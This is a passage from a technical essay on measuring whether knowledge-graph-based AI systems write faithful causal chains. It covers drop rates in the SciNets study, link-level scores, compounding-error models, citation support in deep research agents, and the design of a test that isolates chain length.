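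Dubey reports the model's average ratings of its top three hypotheses for all six questions, including the three with no written chain, so the model must have proposed something for those as well. The average feasibility ratings for those three questions were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.91, compared with 0.88, 0.81 and 0.78 for the other three. The model may have stated a general hypothesis and declined to spell out the mechanism, which would fit Dubey's account. It may also have described a mechanism in a form that the software could not read as a chain, in which case the failure would be the scorer's.

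If a system records a reason whenever it abstains, such as "No paper connects these two concepts," readers can tell the abstention from an empty field, which is only missing data.

### A baseline that could hardly score

The result for ordinary RAG is the most extreme in the study and probably the least informative. Ordinary RAG has no graph to trace a path through, so it's unclear what its symbolic depth of 5.00 measures. Its grounded depth was zero on all 14 questions. Taken literally, this means the language model never linked a cause to an effect when answering questions about scientific mechanisms, which seems unlikely.

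That is hard to believe. In the battery study by Sourav and colleagues, a model without a graph proposed an additive for a gel electrolyte. The additive would disrupt a dense layer of charge and weaken its screening effect. Lithium ions could then shed their solvent more easily, and the resistance would fall. This causal chain has several steps, so its length is not zero, though it may have no support in any paper. More likely, the scorer for the SciNets baseline counted only chains tied to a graph, and so gave zero to any system without one.

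Sourav and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Their basic measures compare a hypothesis with the graph that the model received. When there is no graph, they set the score to 0 by convention and interpret it as "no graph signal available" rather than as a judgment of the text. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the graph appeared to raise coverage of the graph's terms by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain comes from the convention, because the model could have produced some of those terms without the graph.

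They therefore also scored every output against the same full graph, whatever the model had received. This makes the conditions comparable, because a model without a graph gets credit for the graph content it produces from memory. SciNets could do something similar by extracting a chain from the RAG system's prose, using the method it applies to graph-based answers, and checking both chains against the same papers.

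In a small expert test, Sourav and colleagues chose five battery problems on which the hypothesis written with the full graph recovered all of the target concepts and the one written without it recovered none. A materials scientist rated both from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. For scientific plausibility, the hypotheses written without a graph averaged 3.8 and those with the full graph 4.0. For faithfulness to the supplied evidence, they averaged 2.0 and 4.2. One rater and five selected examples can't establish the size of either difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if models can write a sensible mechanism without evidence. A length of zero doesn't capture the plausibility of such an answer.

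### Mostly all or nothing

In the varied strategy, the chains that succeeded were on average about as long as a typical path, so the drop rate of 40.5% doesn't seem to mean that the model typically left out two steps in five. The 14 written chains had 44 nodes in total. The six that failed could have had at most one node each, so the eight that succeeded had between 38 and 44 nodes, or 4.75 to 5.5 on average. The paths averaged 5.14. The successful chains were also well over a step longer than the shortest-path chains.

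The drop rate and the failure rate both mainly reflect the same six runs, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence against longer paths. The six system-level questions show the same split, with drop rates of either 0 to 0.03 or 1.00. If each of those questions had three written chains, then either all three failed or none did. That would point to a cause affecting the whole question, such as its wording, the retrieved papers or the way the software reads the output.

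Path length doesn't explain the split. The three questions that failed had slightly shorter paths on average (3.6) than the three that succeeded (3.87). The question about forgetting in neural networks had the longest paths (4.8), and those paths kept nearly all of their length. Results from six dissimilar questions can't rule out an effect of length, but they don't support one.

Random walks were different because the model shortened chains as well as failing to write some. The 14 chains had only 13 nodes in total, so the four that succeeded averaged at most 3.25 nodes from paths of about 5. The drop rate captures this shortening, which the failure rate misses.

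The published average drop of 40.5% is slightly odd. Six empty chains would by themselves bring the average to 42.9%, while dividing the two average depths gives 38.9%. The average would be 40.5% if five failed chains were empty, the sixth contained one concept from a path of three, and the other eight lost nothing. It could also be 40.5% if one chain were longer than its path and its surplus offset a loss elsewhere, which the formula is meant to prevent. The scores for each run would show which happened.

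### What 14 questions can establish

If the varied strategy's 42.9% failure rate represents six of 14 questions, its 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 67%. The interval for the shortest path, which had no failures, is 0% to about 22%. A paired comparison is more informative because both strategies were tested on the same questions. The varied strategy failed on six questions where the shortest path succeeded, and the reverse never happened. If the two strategies were equally likely to fail, the probability that all six differences favored the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

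This is moderate evidence that the two strategies differ, at least on questions like these. It doesn't establish that length is the reason, because the strategies also select different concepts and kinds of connections. Random walks had about the same symbolic depth as the varied strategy, but they failed on ten questions and the varied strategy failed on six. If length alone determined failure, random walks and the varied strategy should have failed about equally often.

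However, that comparison is weaker than it looks. The same test gives a p-value of at least 0.125, and it reaches that minimum only if random walks failed on all six questions that the varied strategy failed on, plus four more. The difference in written length, 13 nodes in total compared with 44, is more striking, but testing it would require the individual runs.

Each strategy in SciNets apparently ran only once per question, so we can't tell how many of the six failures would recur on a second attempt. Sourav and colleagues checked for this kind of variation in their own study by generating several outputs for some of their problems. Differences between graph conditions were 18.1 times as large as the variation between repeated outputs for Llama-3.1-70B, and 14.7 times as large for Mistral-7B.

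The public record has too little detail to answer these questions. Dubey's paper announces a public dataset with the prompts, the configuration and complete logs for the six system-level questions, but it does not list logs for the 56 runs behind the main table. The project's public code repository describes architecture and evaluation notes but not this dataset, and Dubey writes there that local outputs and debugging files were removed before publication. No replication or revised version of the study seems to have appeared.

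### Comparing links instead of lengths

A better score would compare the links themselves. Let P be the set of links in the selected path and W the set of links in the written chain. Then:

- links kept = |P ∩ W| / |P|
- links added = |W \ P| / |W|

Here P ∩ W contains the links found in both, and W \ P contains those found only in the written chain. The table shows these scores for possible answers based on the four-hop reef path, with drop rate counted in nodes.

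| Written chain | Drop rate | Links kept | Links added |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest clearing → soil runoff → nutrient load → algal growth → coral decline | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| forest clearing → soil runoff → nutrient load → algal growth → low oxygen → coral decline | 0 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| forest clearing → warmer water → bleaching → disease → coral decline | 0 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| soil runoff → nutrient load → algal growth | 0.4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
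| forest clearing → nutrient load → coral decline | 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| none, because the system declines | 1 | 0 of 4 | undefined |

Three very different chains have a drop rate of 0, and only one of them copies the path. Of the two chains with a drop rate of 0.4, one is a faithful excerpt that lacks both endpoints, much like the single strong links that Okonkwo and colleagues saw models reduce long paths to. The other has both endpoints but no link from the path.

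Its two added links are shortcuts, since each joins two concepts in the order they appear on the path but skips the one between them. Counting shortcuts separately from links that introduce new concepts is useful because a shortcut can often be repaired by restoring the missing step. For a new concept such as "low oxygen", the evaluator has to go back to the papers, because P4 may discuss oxygen and the extractor may have missed it. Each added link therefore needs a claim-level check against the papers, as does each kept link.

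These scores require turning the prose into a chain. If a model does this, it can make the same extraction errors as when it built the graph, so a person should check a sample. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues avoid this step with a measure called *answer reasoning faithfulness*. They take every link in the retrieved graph whose two concepts both appear in the answer, and calculate the share whose relation label also appears there.

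This score is easy to automate, but it has gaps. An answer that says nutrients "accelerate" algal growth fails if the label is "speeds up", while an answer that denies that nutrients speed up algal growth could pass. The score also doesn't penalize missing steps. It is undefined for the chain from forest clearing to nutrient load to coral decline, because no two of those concepts share an edge in the reef graph. The companion measure, *answer grounding rate*, is the share of concepts in the answer that also occur in the retrieved graph. The same chain scores 3 out of 3 on this measure. The chain through warmer water scores 2 out of 5, so the measure at least detects concepts from outside the graph.

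Scoring relations by looking for typical words is riskier still, because a sentence can sound causal without stating the correct cause. Sourav and colleagues count a mechanism as present if the text contains words such as "because" or "via". By this measure, Mistral-7B scored 0.08 higher with the graph's relation labels shuffled than with the correct labels.

Empty results need their own rules. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues report a score as not applicable when there is nothing to divide by, and publish the number of such cases alongside it. Questions whose concepts the retrieved graph does not connect go into a separate group instead of counting as paths of length zero. For written chains, a builder could count four outcomes:

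- The software found no path.
- It found a path, but the model declined to write a chain and gave a reason.
- The model wrote something, but the scorer could not recover a chain from it.
- The model wrote a chain with at least two concepts.

The averages for links kept and links added should cover only the last group and be reported beside the counts for all four groups. The varied strategy in SciNets would then have eight written chains, and its other six runs would fall into one of the middle two groups, so a reader could tell whether Dubey is right to call those six runs abstentions.

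An evaluator can compare two strategies on these scores with the paired permutation test that Sourav and colleagues use. For each question, the evaluator subtracts one strategy's score from the other's, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. This test uses the size of each difference, unlike a count of failures, so it can detect a strategy that loses a few links on every question.

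Some systems grade the hypothesis against its sources without scoring the path that led to it. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that looks for unsolved problems, proposes hypotheses and grades each one "full", "partial" or "none" according to how far its cited documents support it. The system can also attach to each gap in the graph the numbers of up to six papers that the surrounding relations came from, so the model doesn't have to find the evidence itself. The grade measures support, which drop rate does not, but a single grade can't show which link in a four-hop chain is weak.

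The same grade also guides revision. If a hypothesis gets a weak grade, the model writes a new version, which replaces the old one only if the grade improves. Anyone who copies this design should use a different judge, or people, for the final evaluation, because the system will tend to keep versions that its own judge overrated.

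## Testing whether longer chains cost fidelity

Dubey found more failures on longer paths, as one would expect if every extra link is another chance for error. In the simplest model, each link is right with probability p, independently of the others, so a chain of L links is entirely right with probability p^L. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same rule for reasoning steps: (1 − ε)^N for N steps with an error rate of ε per step.

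| Probability that each link is right | Chain of 3 links | Chain of 5 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.976 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The 0.976 matches the 2.4% of anomalous triples in the DualGraph study, and 0.90 is a guess at a messier graph. Adding two links causes a drop of four percentage points in the cleaner graph and 14 in the messier one, so the effect of length depends mostly on how good the links are.

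In this model, every link is equally reliable, so long chains fail more often only because they contain more links. A lower success rate for whole chains is therefore not evidence that an AI system gets worse at each link as chains grow. A study has to score the links separately to test for that.

### When errors don't multiply

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) writes the probability that a chain of L steps succeeds as a product of conditional probabilities, where each is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps were. This factorization always holds, but it reduces to p^L only if every conditional probability equals p, and often they won't all be equal.

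Suppose a system retrieves the wrong papers for 10% of questions and gets every link wrong on those, but gets every link right on the rest. Then each link is right 90% of the time, and so is a whole chain, whatever its length. In the six questions that went through the whole SciNets system, the chains either kept nearly all their length or vanished, which looks more like this case than like steady decay.

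Error rates can also differ between links. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that an error rate of 1% per token would leave only 37% of 100-token texts correct, yet models write coherent text many pages long. It attributes this to errors concentrating at a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. Errors could similarly concentrate at the link where a chain crosses from one field to another. If that link is right 70% of the time and every other link 99%, a three-link chain succeeds 69% of the time and a five-link chain 67%. Fitting p^L to the three-link result would predict 53% for five links.

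Later checks can repair links too. If a check fixes half of the bad links in the messier graph, p rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the five-link chain succeeds 77% of the time instead of 59%. But revision can also damage parts that were correct. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), deep research agents lost coverage and citation quality when they revised their reports. A more capable model, o3-deep-research, had the same problem in a small test on ten questions. A builder who relies on a repair step should measure both the errors it fixes and the damage it does.

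### True links that don't combine

The errors above make p^L too low or too high. A more basic problem, as with the reef papers, is that a chain can be wrong even when every link in it is right.

*ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a causal chain can fail even when each link is true on its own. In a *threshold effect*, the first cause produces too little of the intermediate effect to bring about the final one. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows tens of milliliters and dehydration takes hundreds. In *scene drift*, the two links belong to different situations. A dispute can lead to a red card in a football match, but not if the dispute took place in a video game.

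The researchers took chains of five events from two existing graphs of causal links, one Chinese and one English, and had annotators mark the first link where each chain broke. The published counts imply that 79% of the 1,400 English chains held for at least two links and 57% for at least three. In the test portion, the reported recall figures imply that 55 of 224 chains (25%) held for all four. Some of these breaks may come from false links in the graph. Most of the English events are single words, which leave out the conditions that would show a mismatch, so these losses are probably close to the worst case. Still, they are far larger than extraction errors of a few percent would produce.

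Medicine has a well-known example in which the combined conclusion came out backward. As *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts, a drug reduced irregular heart rhythms called ventricular arrhythmias, and these arrhythmias were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* passes on three questions for judging the risk of it, which work just as well for a link A → B → C in a concept graph:

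- Might A harm C by some route that does not go through B?
- Might something else explain the association between B and C?
- Might A change B in different people from those in whom B changes C?

For the reef papers, the third question is about places and species, such as whether P3's alga grows on P4's reefs at all. An answer that extends its sources' claims to places or species they don't cover makes what *FindLink* (2026) calls a boundary error.

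Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), even those who deny it in general accept it for simple chains in which the last effect depends on the first cause. Courts are stricter, and one ruled that negligently lighting a match was not a legal cause of an executive's death at the end of a long chain of events. The paper also describes the legal scholar Michael Moore's view that causation comes in degrees and can weaken along a chain. On that view, a long chain may justify only "might contribute to" even when each link justifies "causes".

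A builder can add this to the model by scoring the joins. A chain of L links has L − 1 joins, so if each join holds with probability q, and all links and joins are independent, the whole chain holds with probability p^L × q^(L−1). With p at 0.976 and q at 0.90, that gives 0.75 for three links and 0.58 for five. The links in this example rarely fail, so most of the drop comes from the joins.

### More hops

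Experiments on hop count mostly score whether the final answer is correct, which is related to whether it is supported but not the same. The clearest recent example is *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, so they had to answer immediately without writing down intermediate steps.

In one test, the prompt listed the edges of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes. Three of the largest models (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) named a node one hop from the starting node 99% to 100% of the time, but named a node exactly two hops away 9% to 40% of the time.

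The other test is closer to following a path. Its questions combined real facts from Wikidata. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" takes two hops. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same three models were right at least 94% of the time up to three hops, but their accuracy dropped quickly beyond that. The table compares Kimi's results with what p^L predicts from its score at three hops.

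| Hops | Kimi, facts in the prompt | Predicted by p^L |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 99% |
| 5 | 58% | 98% |
| 6 | 29% | 98% |

This looks more like a limit on how many steps a model can do without writing them out than a slow accumulation of independent errors. The limit came sooner when the model had to recall the facts instead of reading them in the prompt. Accuracy was then 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% from four hops on, even though the researchers used only chains whose separate facts the model knew.

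ImplicitHop is weak evidence about written chains, though it is better evidence against asking a model to go directly from a long path to a conclusion. A system that writes an explanation hop by hop works under nearly the opposite condition to ImplicitHop, because it writes each step before starting the next.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, tested a system that builds a graph for each question, first from the model's memory and then with corrections from Wikipedia and Google. On HotpotQA, a set of general questions labeled by the number of hops they need, all five models became less accurate and the graphs grew larger as the number of hops increased. The researchers suggest that larger graphs contain more candidate paths, which makes the right answer harder to pick out. This is plausible, but the comparison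 doesn't separate the effect of larger graphs from the effect of harder questions.

Canedo varied the size of the graph separately. Going from 50 to 200 triples made no measurable difference as long as the path to the answer stayed in the prompt. This is evidence against size as the explanation, at least for graphs of this kind.

In Canedo's own results, the average F1 score of six models fell from 0.823 at one hop to 0.567 at two, 0.311 at three and 0.208 at four. But every one- and two-hop question came from one benchmark and every longer question from another. The supplied graph contained the answer for 76 of 82 questions in the first benchmark and only 16 of 43 in the second, and only 12 questions had four hops. Canedo rightly declines to infer a depth threshold from these results.

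Accuracy doesn't always fall as chains get longer. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) tested models trained to navigate graphs. The accuracy of two models stayed fairly stable between two and three hops on one dataset. A third tended to improve with more hops on another dataset, though it remained less accurate than the stronger models. Navigating a graph is a different skill from explaining a path in prose.

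### More searches

The most direct evidence that depth hurts citations concerns search depth. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), an audit conducted at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models. An agent with web search wrote a report for each query, software extracted each claim with its citation, and a judge model decided whether the cited page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims.

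The researchers then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls:

| Maximum tool calls | Supported citations, GPT-5.4 | Supported citations, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of supported citations fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models still find suitable pages but become overloaded with information and misreport what the pages contain.

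The downward trend appears in both models. Because the researchers set the call limit, harder questions can't explain the trend if they used the same queries at every setting. The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, but the two-call figures could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 supported) and five for Opus 4.6 (four supported). With samples that small, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and 38% to 96% for Opus 4.6. Excluding the two-call runs, GPT-5.4 falls only nine points between 10 and 100 calls before the sudden drop at 150.

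The number of queries is also unclear. The paper describes 130, but the success rates of all 14 models are multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be with 30 queries per model. The queries came from two benchmarks of general web research, and the models were not tested on scientific papers.

The scoring may also penalize long reports. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it. A report with more background sentences would then have more unsupported pairs, even if its author meant the citation only for the last sentence. The judge also checks one citation at a time, so it would reject a claim that is supported only by two pages together. A deeper search probably leads to more such claims.

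It's also unclear how much of each page the fact-checking judge received. The researchers cut pages to 5,000 characters for the relevance judge but state no limit for the fact-checking judge. If the same cut applied, some correct citations would have failed because their evidence came later on the page, as happened with Cochran's shortened passages. The researchers calibrated the fact-checking judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which would catch these errors only if the reviewers looked at the full pages.

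Longer chains could plausibly reduce fidelity. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fill gaps in the evidence from memory to complete a report's structure, and agents that drift from the question as their context fills up. Both problems could grow with the length of a run, although these descriptions don't establish how fast.

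### When more work helped

Several studies point the other way, or at least show no harm.

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at low and once at high reasoning effort. The share they could match to a real publication rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, a gain of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3). The model had no search tool, and the study measured only whether the references exist, not whether they support a claim.

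In *PaperMind* (2026), models had to reason over evidence from several scientific sources. Raising the limit on tool calls from four to six helped the most, going to eight added little, and ten made results slightly worse. More searching can also find papers that a short search misses, but a support score would not measure this added coverage. For one query in *ScholarQuest* (2026), an agent found nine of 11 relevant papers in its first four searches and the last two by following citations, using 20 tool calls in total. Two other systems stopped at eight and seven.

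*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made research questions vaguer by removing details such as the time period or technical terms. The agents searched more broadly and retrieved more new documents, but citation precision did not change significantly. For the vaguest questions, it rose by 0.45 percentage points with the DR Tulu agent and fell by 2.14 with GPT-5.4. The tests used both general questions and scientific ones from OpenScholar's benchmark. This result makes simple overload less convincing as a general explanation, but it does not refute the PwC result, because searching more broadly is not the same as searching more.

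How much of each source the model reads may matter more than how many searches it runs. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write cited briefs on 63 research questions from a collection of machine learning papers. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The briefs also contained more claims, so the model didn't improve by writing less. An agent that has to fit 100 sources into the space it would otherwise give ten reads less of each one. Deep searches might therefore lower support because the model reads too little of each source, which a builder could fix without reducing the number of searches.

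Instructions to reason in more steps have had mixed results. When Canedo told models to think step by step and follow connections one hop at a time, F1 fell by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions with two or more hops. Making them list their evidence before answering raised the share of cited triples that were in the graph by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021.

### What changes along with depth

Almost every comparison above changes something besides depth, and Canedo documents how misleading this can be. In one experiment, a difference in the questions tested made extra facts appear to help. Prompts with only the necessary triples scored 0.591, and prompts with 25 triples scored 0.737. The software had skipped any question whose graph was smaller than the target size, so the 25-triple prompts covered fewer and easier questions, with an average of 1.49 hops instead of 2.11. On the 77 questions that all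 conditions shared, prompts with only the necessary triples scored 0.752 and 25-triple prompts scored 0.737, a difference that could be due to chance.

Search depth has a similar problem when the agent decides how long to search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources for popular papers and about 65 for recent or rarely cited ones. All three models in the study searched for more than 97% of the recent papers but got only 65% of the bibliographic details right. A plot of accuracy against search depth would show lower accuracy with more searching, simply because models search more when a question is hard.

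| What changes | How it can look like an effect of length | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Path strategy | Searches for varied paths select odder connections as well as longer ones, as in SciNets. | Use one selection rule for all lengths. |
| Question difficulty | Concepts that are far apart may also be harder to explain. | Compare paths between the same two concepts. |
| Sparse evidence | Long paths may cross areas with few papers. | Match the support for each edge. |
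| Answer length | A longer answer contains more claims that can fail. | Fix the number of words, and score each claim. |
| Model strength | Researchers may test longer chains on newer or larger models. | Run every length on every model. |

Stronger models don't always have a higher share of supported citations. In the PwC audit, 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations were supported, compared with 54.2% for the newer Opus 4.6.

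### A test that isolates length

A fair test needs pairs of paths that start and end at the same concepts but differ in length, such as three hops and five. The reef graph has one such pair, with three and four hops. Graphs as sparse as Dubey's may have almost none, so the experimenter has to use a larger graph or build one around well-studied processes.

1. **Check the edges.** Two people compare every edge with its source sentence, without knowing which path it belongs to. They also check every join for matching species, doses and settings. Pairs stay in the test only if both paths pass, and only if their edges have similar numbers of papers and types of study behind them.
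2. **Choose paths the same way.** If several eligible paths have the required length, software picks one at random. *Bounded Path Context* (2026) is a good model for this kind of control. Its experiment changes how much of a path's history the model sees while keeping the graph, search depth, search width and answer format fixed.
3. **Equalize the prompt.** A five-hop path brings more source passages with it than a three-hop path. Adding related passages from off the path to the shorter prompt makes the amount of text equal.
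4. **Fix the answer length.** Each explanation gets, say, 250 words. This leaves less room per hop on the longer path, so a second run should allow 50 words per hop instead. If long chains do worse only in the first run, crowding is the likely cause.
5. **Score claims and joins.** The judge sees the full cited passages and doesn't know the length of the original path. People label a sample of the same claims.
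6. **Report refusals separately.** A missing chain is a different outcome from an unsupported one.

The test should have two main scores, fixed in advance. The share of supported links shows whether each link becomes less reliable as the path grows. The share of chains with every link and join supported shows how reliable the chains are for a reader. If only the second score falls, the decline is no more than expected from compounding the same error rate over more steps. If both fall, the model is also writing less reliable links on longer paths.

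Because people have already removed bad edges and bad joins, any remaining failures come from the writing. Running the same pairs without that filter would show how much the graph's own errors add. A third length, such as seven hops, would also be worth testing, since ImplicitHop's sharp drop after three hops shows that comparing only two lengths could miss a sudden drop.

### How many questions it needs

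For a paired comparison with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is about

n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², computed with more decimal places and then rounded. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is roughly the share of pairs in which one chain succeeds and the other fails.

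Chaganti's confidence intervals imply a σ of about 0.18 to 0.22 for the share of supported claims. The table uses 0.22 for the share of supported links. For whole chains, it uses the success rates from p^L and assumes the two chains in a pair succeed independently.

| Score | Difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain supported, p = 0.90 | 73% vs. 59% | 188 |
| Whole chain supported, p = 0.976 | 93% vs. 89% | 681 |
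| Share of links supported | 10 points | 38 |
| Share of links supported | 5 points | 152 |
| Share of links supported | 3 points | 423 |

About 200 complete pairs would therefore be enough to detect the 14-point drop for whole chains and a five-point drop per link. SciNets, by comparison, had 14 questions. With a three-hop and a five-hop path in each pair, the test would require judging 1,600 links and 1,200 joins, which is feasible with a judge model and human checks on a sample.

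The σ for links may be too low. If links are right 90% of the time, chance alone produces a σ of 0.22 when comparing chains of three and five links, and any real variation between questions adds to it. If σ were 0.30, detecting a five-point difference would take 283 pairs. A pilot with 30 pairs would give a better estimate before the full test.

Missing chains further raise the number of pairs needed. If six of every 14 long paths produced no chain, as with the varied strategy in SciNets, an experimenter would need to start with 350 pairs to end up with 200. Those 200 would also be the easier ones, which could hide an effect of length. To guard against this, a second analysis can include all 350 pairs and count each missing chain as "no supported chain delivered".

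A strict judge makes real differences look smaller. Cochran's judge accepted about 60% of the claims that people considered supported and none of the others. With this judge, a true difference of five points would appear as three, and the number of pairs of paths needed to detect it would rise from 152 to 423. Improving the judge may well be easier than finding another 271 pairs.

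## Setting a depth limit and handling chains that fail

No study has established how many hops a chain can have before it becomes unreliable, but a builder still has to set a limit and decide what the system does when a chain fails a check. Dubey found that shortest paths were stable but conservative, which makes them a sensible default.

### A working procedure

1. Find the shortest path within the hop limit, using only edges that have a sentence from a paper attached.
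2. Extend the path only if the question needs an intermediate step that the short path leaves out. A longer path that merely looks more interesting doesn't qualify.
3. Check each link, as worded in the answer, against the full passage from the paper.
4. Check the joined conclusion separately. First compare the conditions in neighboring papers, then ask whether the papers together support the conclusion.
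5. Publish the chain, shorten it, mark it as conjecture or abstain.

For the third step, Hirsch and colleagues use a safeguard worth copying. Their judge model must quote the supporting passages word for word, and software rejects any quotation that isn't in the source text, so the judge can't rely on invented evidence.

A chain of L links needs L link checks, L − 1 join checks and one check of the conclusion, or 2L in total. That is six checks for three links and ten for five. Checking can use more tokens than writing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), splitting answers into claims and checking them accounted for most of the token volume, over 63 million input tokens. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1-mini for these stages, at roughly one-twentieth of the cost, and kept GPT-5.4 for writing and rewriting. A builder who does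 the same should first compare the cheaper model's judgments with human labels.

### One weak link in the reef chain

The ecologist asked whether clearing forest harms coral reefs. The shortest path has three hops and goes through cloudy water. The question doesn't mention nutrients or algae, so there is no reason for the system to extend the path.

| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| forest clearing → soil runoff | P1 | Supported for steep slopes in one river basin |
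| soil runoff → cloudy water | P2 | Supported in a simulation of one wet season |
| cloudy water → coral decline | P4 | Supported only as a correlation |
| Is it the same kind of runoff? | P1, P2 | Neither paper compares them |
| Is the water equally cloudy? | P2, P4 | Neither paper compares them |
| Forest clearing causes coral decline | P1, P2, P4 | Not supported |

The last link is the weak one. Switching to the four-hop path wouldn't repair it, because that path ends with the same surveys and adds a tank experiment and another join. The system could instead run one more search, for an experiment on cloudy water and coral. Suppose it finds none. It then has four options:

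| Outcome | When it fits | What the ecologist would read |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The claim passes as worded | The three findings, each with its qualifier and citation |
| Shorten | The last link fails, but the rest is still useful | "Clearing forest might make coastal water cloudier." |
| Mark as conjecture | The links make the idea plausible, but nobody has tested the whole route | "Clearing forest might contribute to coral decline by making water cloudy. None of these papers tests the whole route, and the link to coral is a correlation." |
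| Abstain | The question asks for more than the papers contain | "These papers can't show how much coral this clearing would kill." |

The best answer here combines the three findings with the conjecture. The shortened version is safer but no longer answers the question.

Shortening a chain also raises its support score automatically. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes this effect as partly a measurement artifact in its own test of one-sentence answers. Systems should cut chains only at the ends, because removing steps from the middle creates a new link that needs its own evidence.

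A conjecture label can also be misused. The cardiology study instructed its model not to hedge because hedged language can let errors get past the checker, and adding "might" to every sentence would have that effect. The label should name the untested step, and the system should check everything else as usual.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HyGRAIL*, describe a system that looks for missing links in a materials science graph. They instruct the model that turns graph evidence into text to keep that evidence separate from any background knowledge it adds, but they did not test this instruction by itself. In their best configuration, fixed sentence templates, which add no background knowledge, gave an F1 score of 0.429, compared with 0.337 for text written by a model. The score measures how well the system identified real links, so it is only indirect evidence about unsupported text. Still,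 templates take little compute and are easy to check, so a builder could use them for the evidence and let the model write only the conjecture.

### What repairs have achieved

Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two small changes to AI-Q, the system in which the orchestrator had introduced most of the final errors. Each test used 50 questions. One change gave the orchestrator raw excerpts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes, which raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other added a line to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information, which raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Report quality stayed about the same in both cases.

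The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so chance could explain a five-point gain. The changes are still worth trying because they take little work. After the prompt change, the researcher's share of the final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. That share would rise if the orchestrator made fewer errors, even if the researcher's notes were no worse.

OpenScholar's self-feedback loop is a larger intervention. Asai and colleagues removed it, and separately removed the final citation check, to see what each contributed on the computer science questions:

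| Version | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 | 8B model: correctness | 8B model: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without the citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |

The citation check helped both models. Feedback improved GPT-4o's citations by 8.5 points but made the 8B model's slightly worse. Asai and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from feedback. Another possible reason is that they trained the 8B model on output from this loop, so its first drafts may already include most of the improvement.

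The full system cost about $0.05 per question with GPT-4o, compared with $0.01 for a single draft from retrieved passages. Revision also sometimes made the draft worse. When the researchers used the loop to produce training data, the model comparing drafts preferred the first draft to the final one about 20% of the time, because the final one was over-edited or repetitive. A system should therefore keep the first draft and replace it only if the revision passes more checks.

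A stricter pipeline achieved less in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026), which tested it on 47 scientific questions, each with ten supplied papers. The pipeline dropped low-scoring passages before writing, then removed citations that did not support their claims. The share of claims supported by the cited papers rose only from 74.1% to 75.8%, which was not statistically significant. The share supported by any of the ten papers rose from 74.1% to 78.4%. Coverage of the expected points fell from 0.210 to 0.152, and the relevance score fell from 0.531 to 0.476, partly because that score penalizes abstentions.

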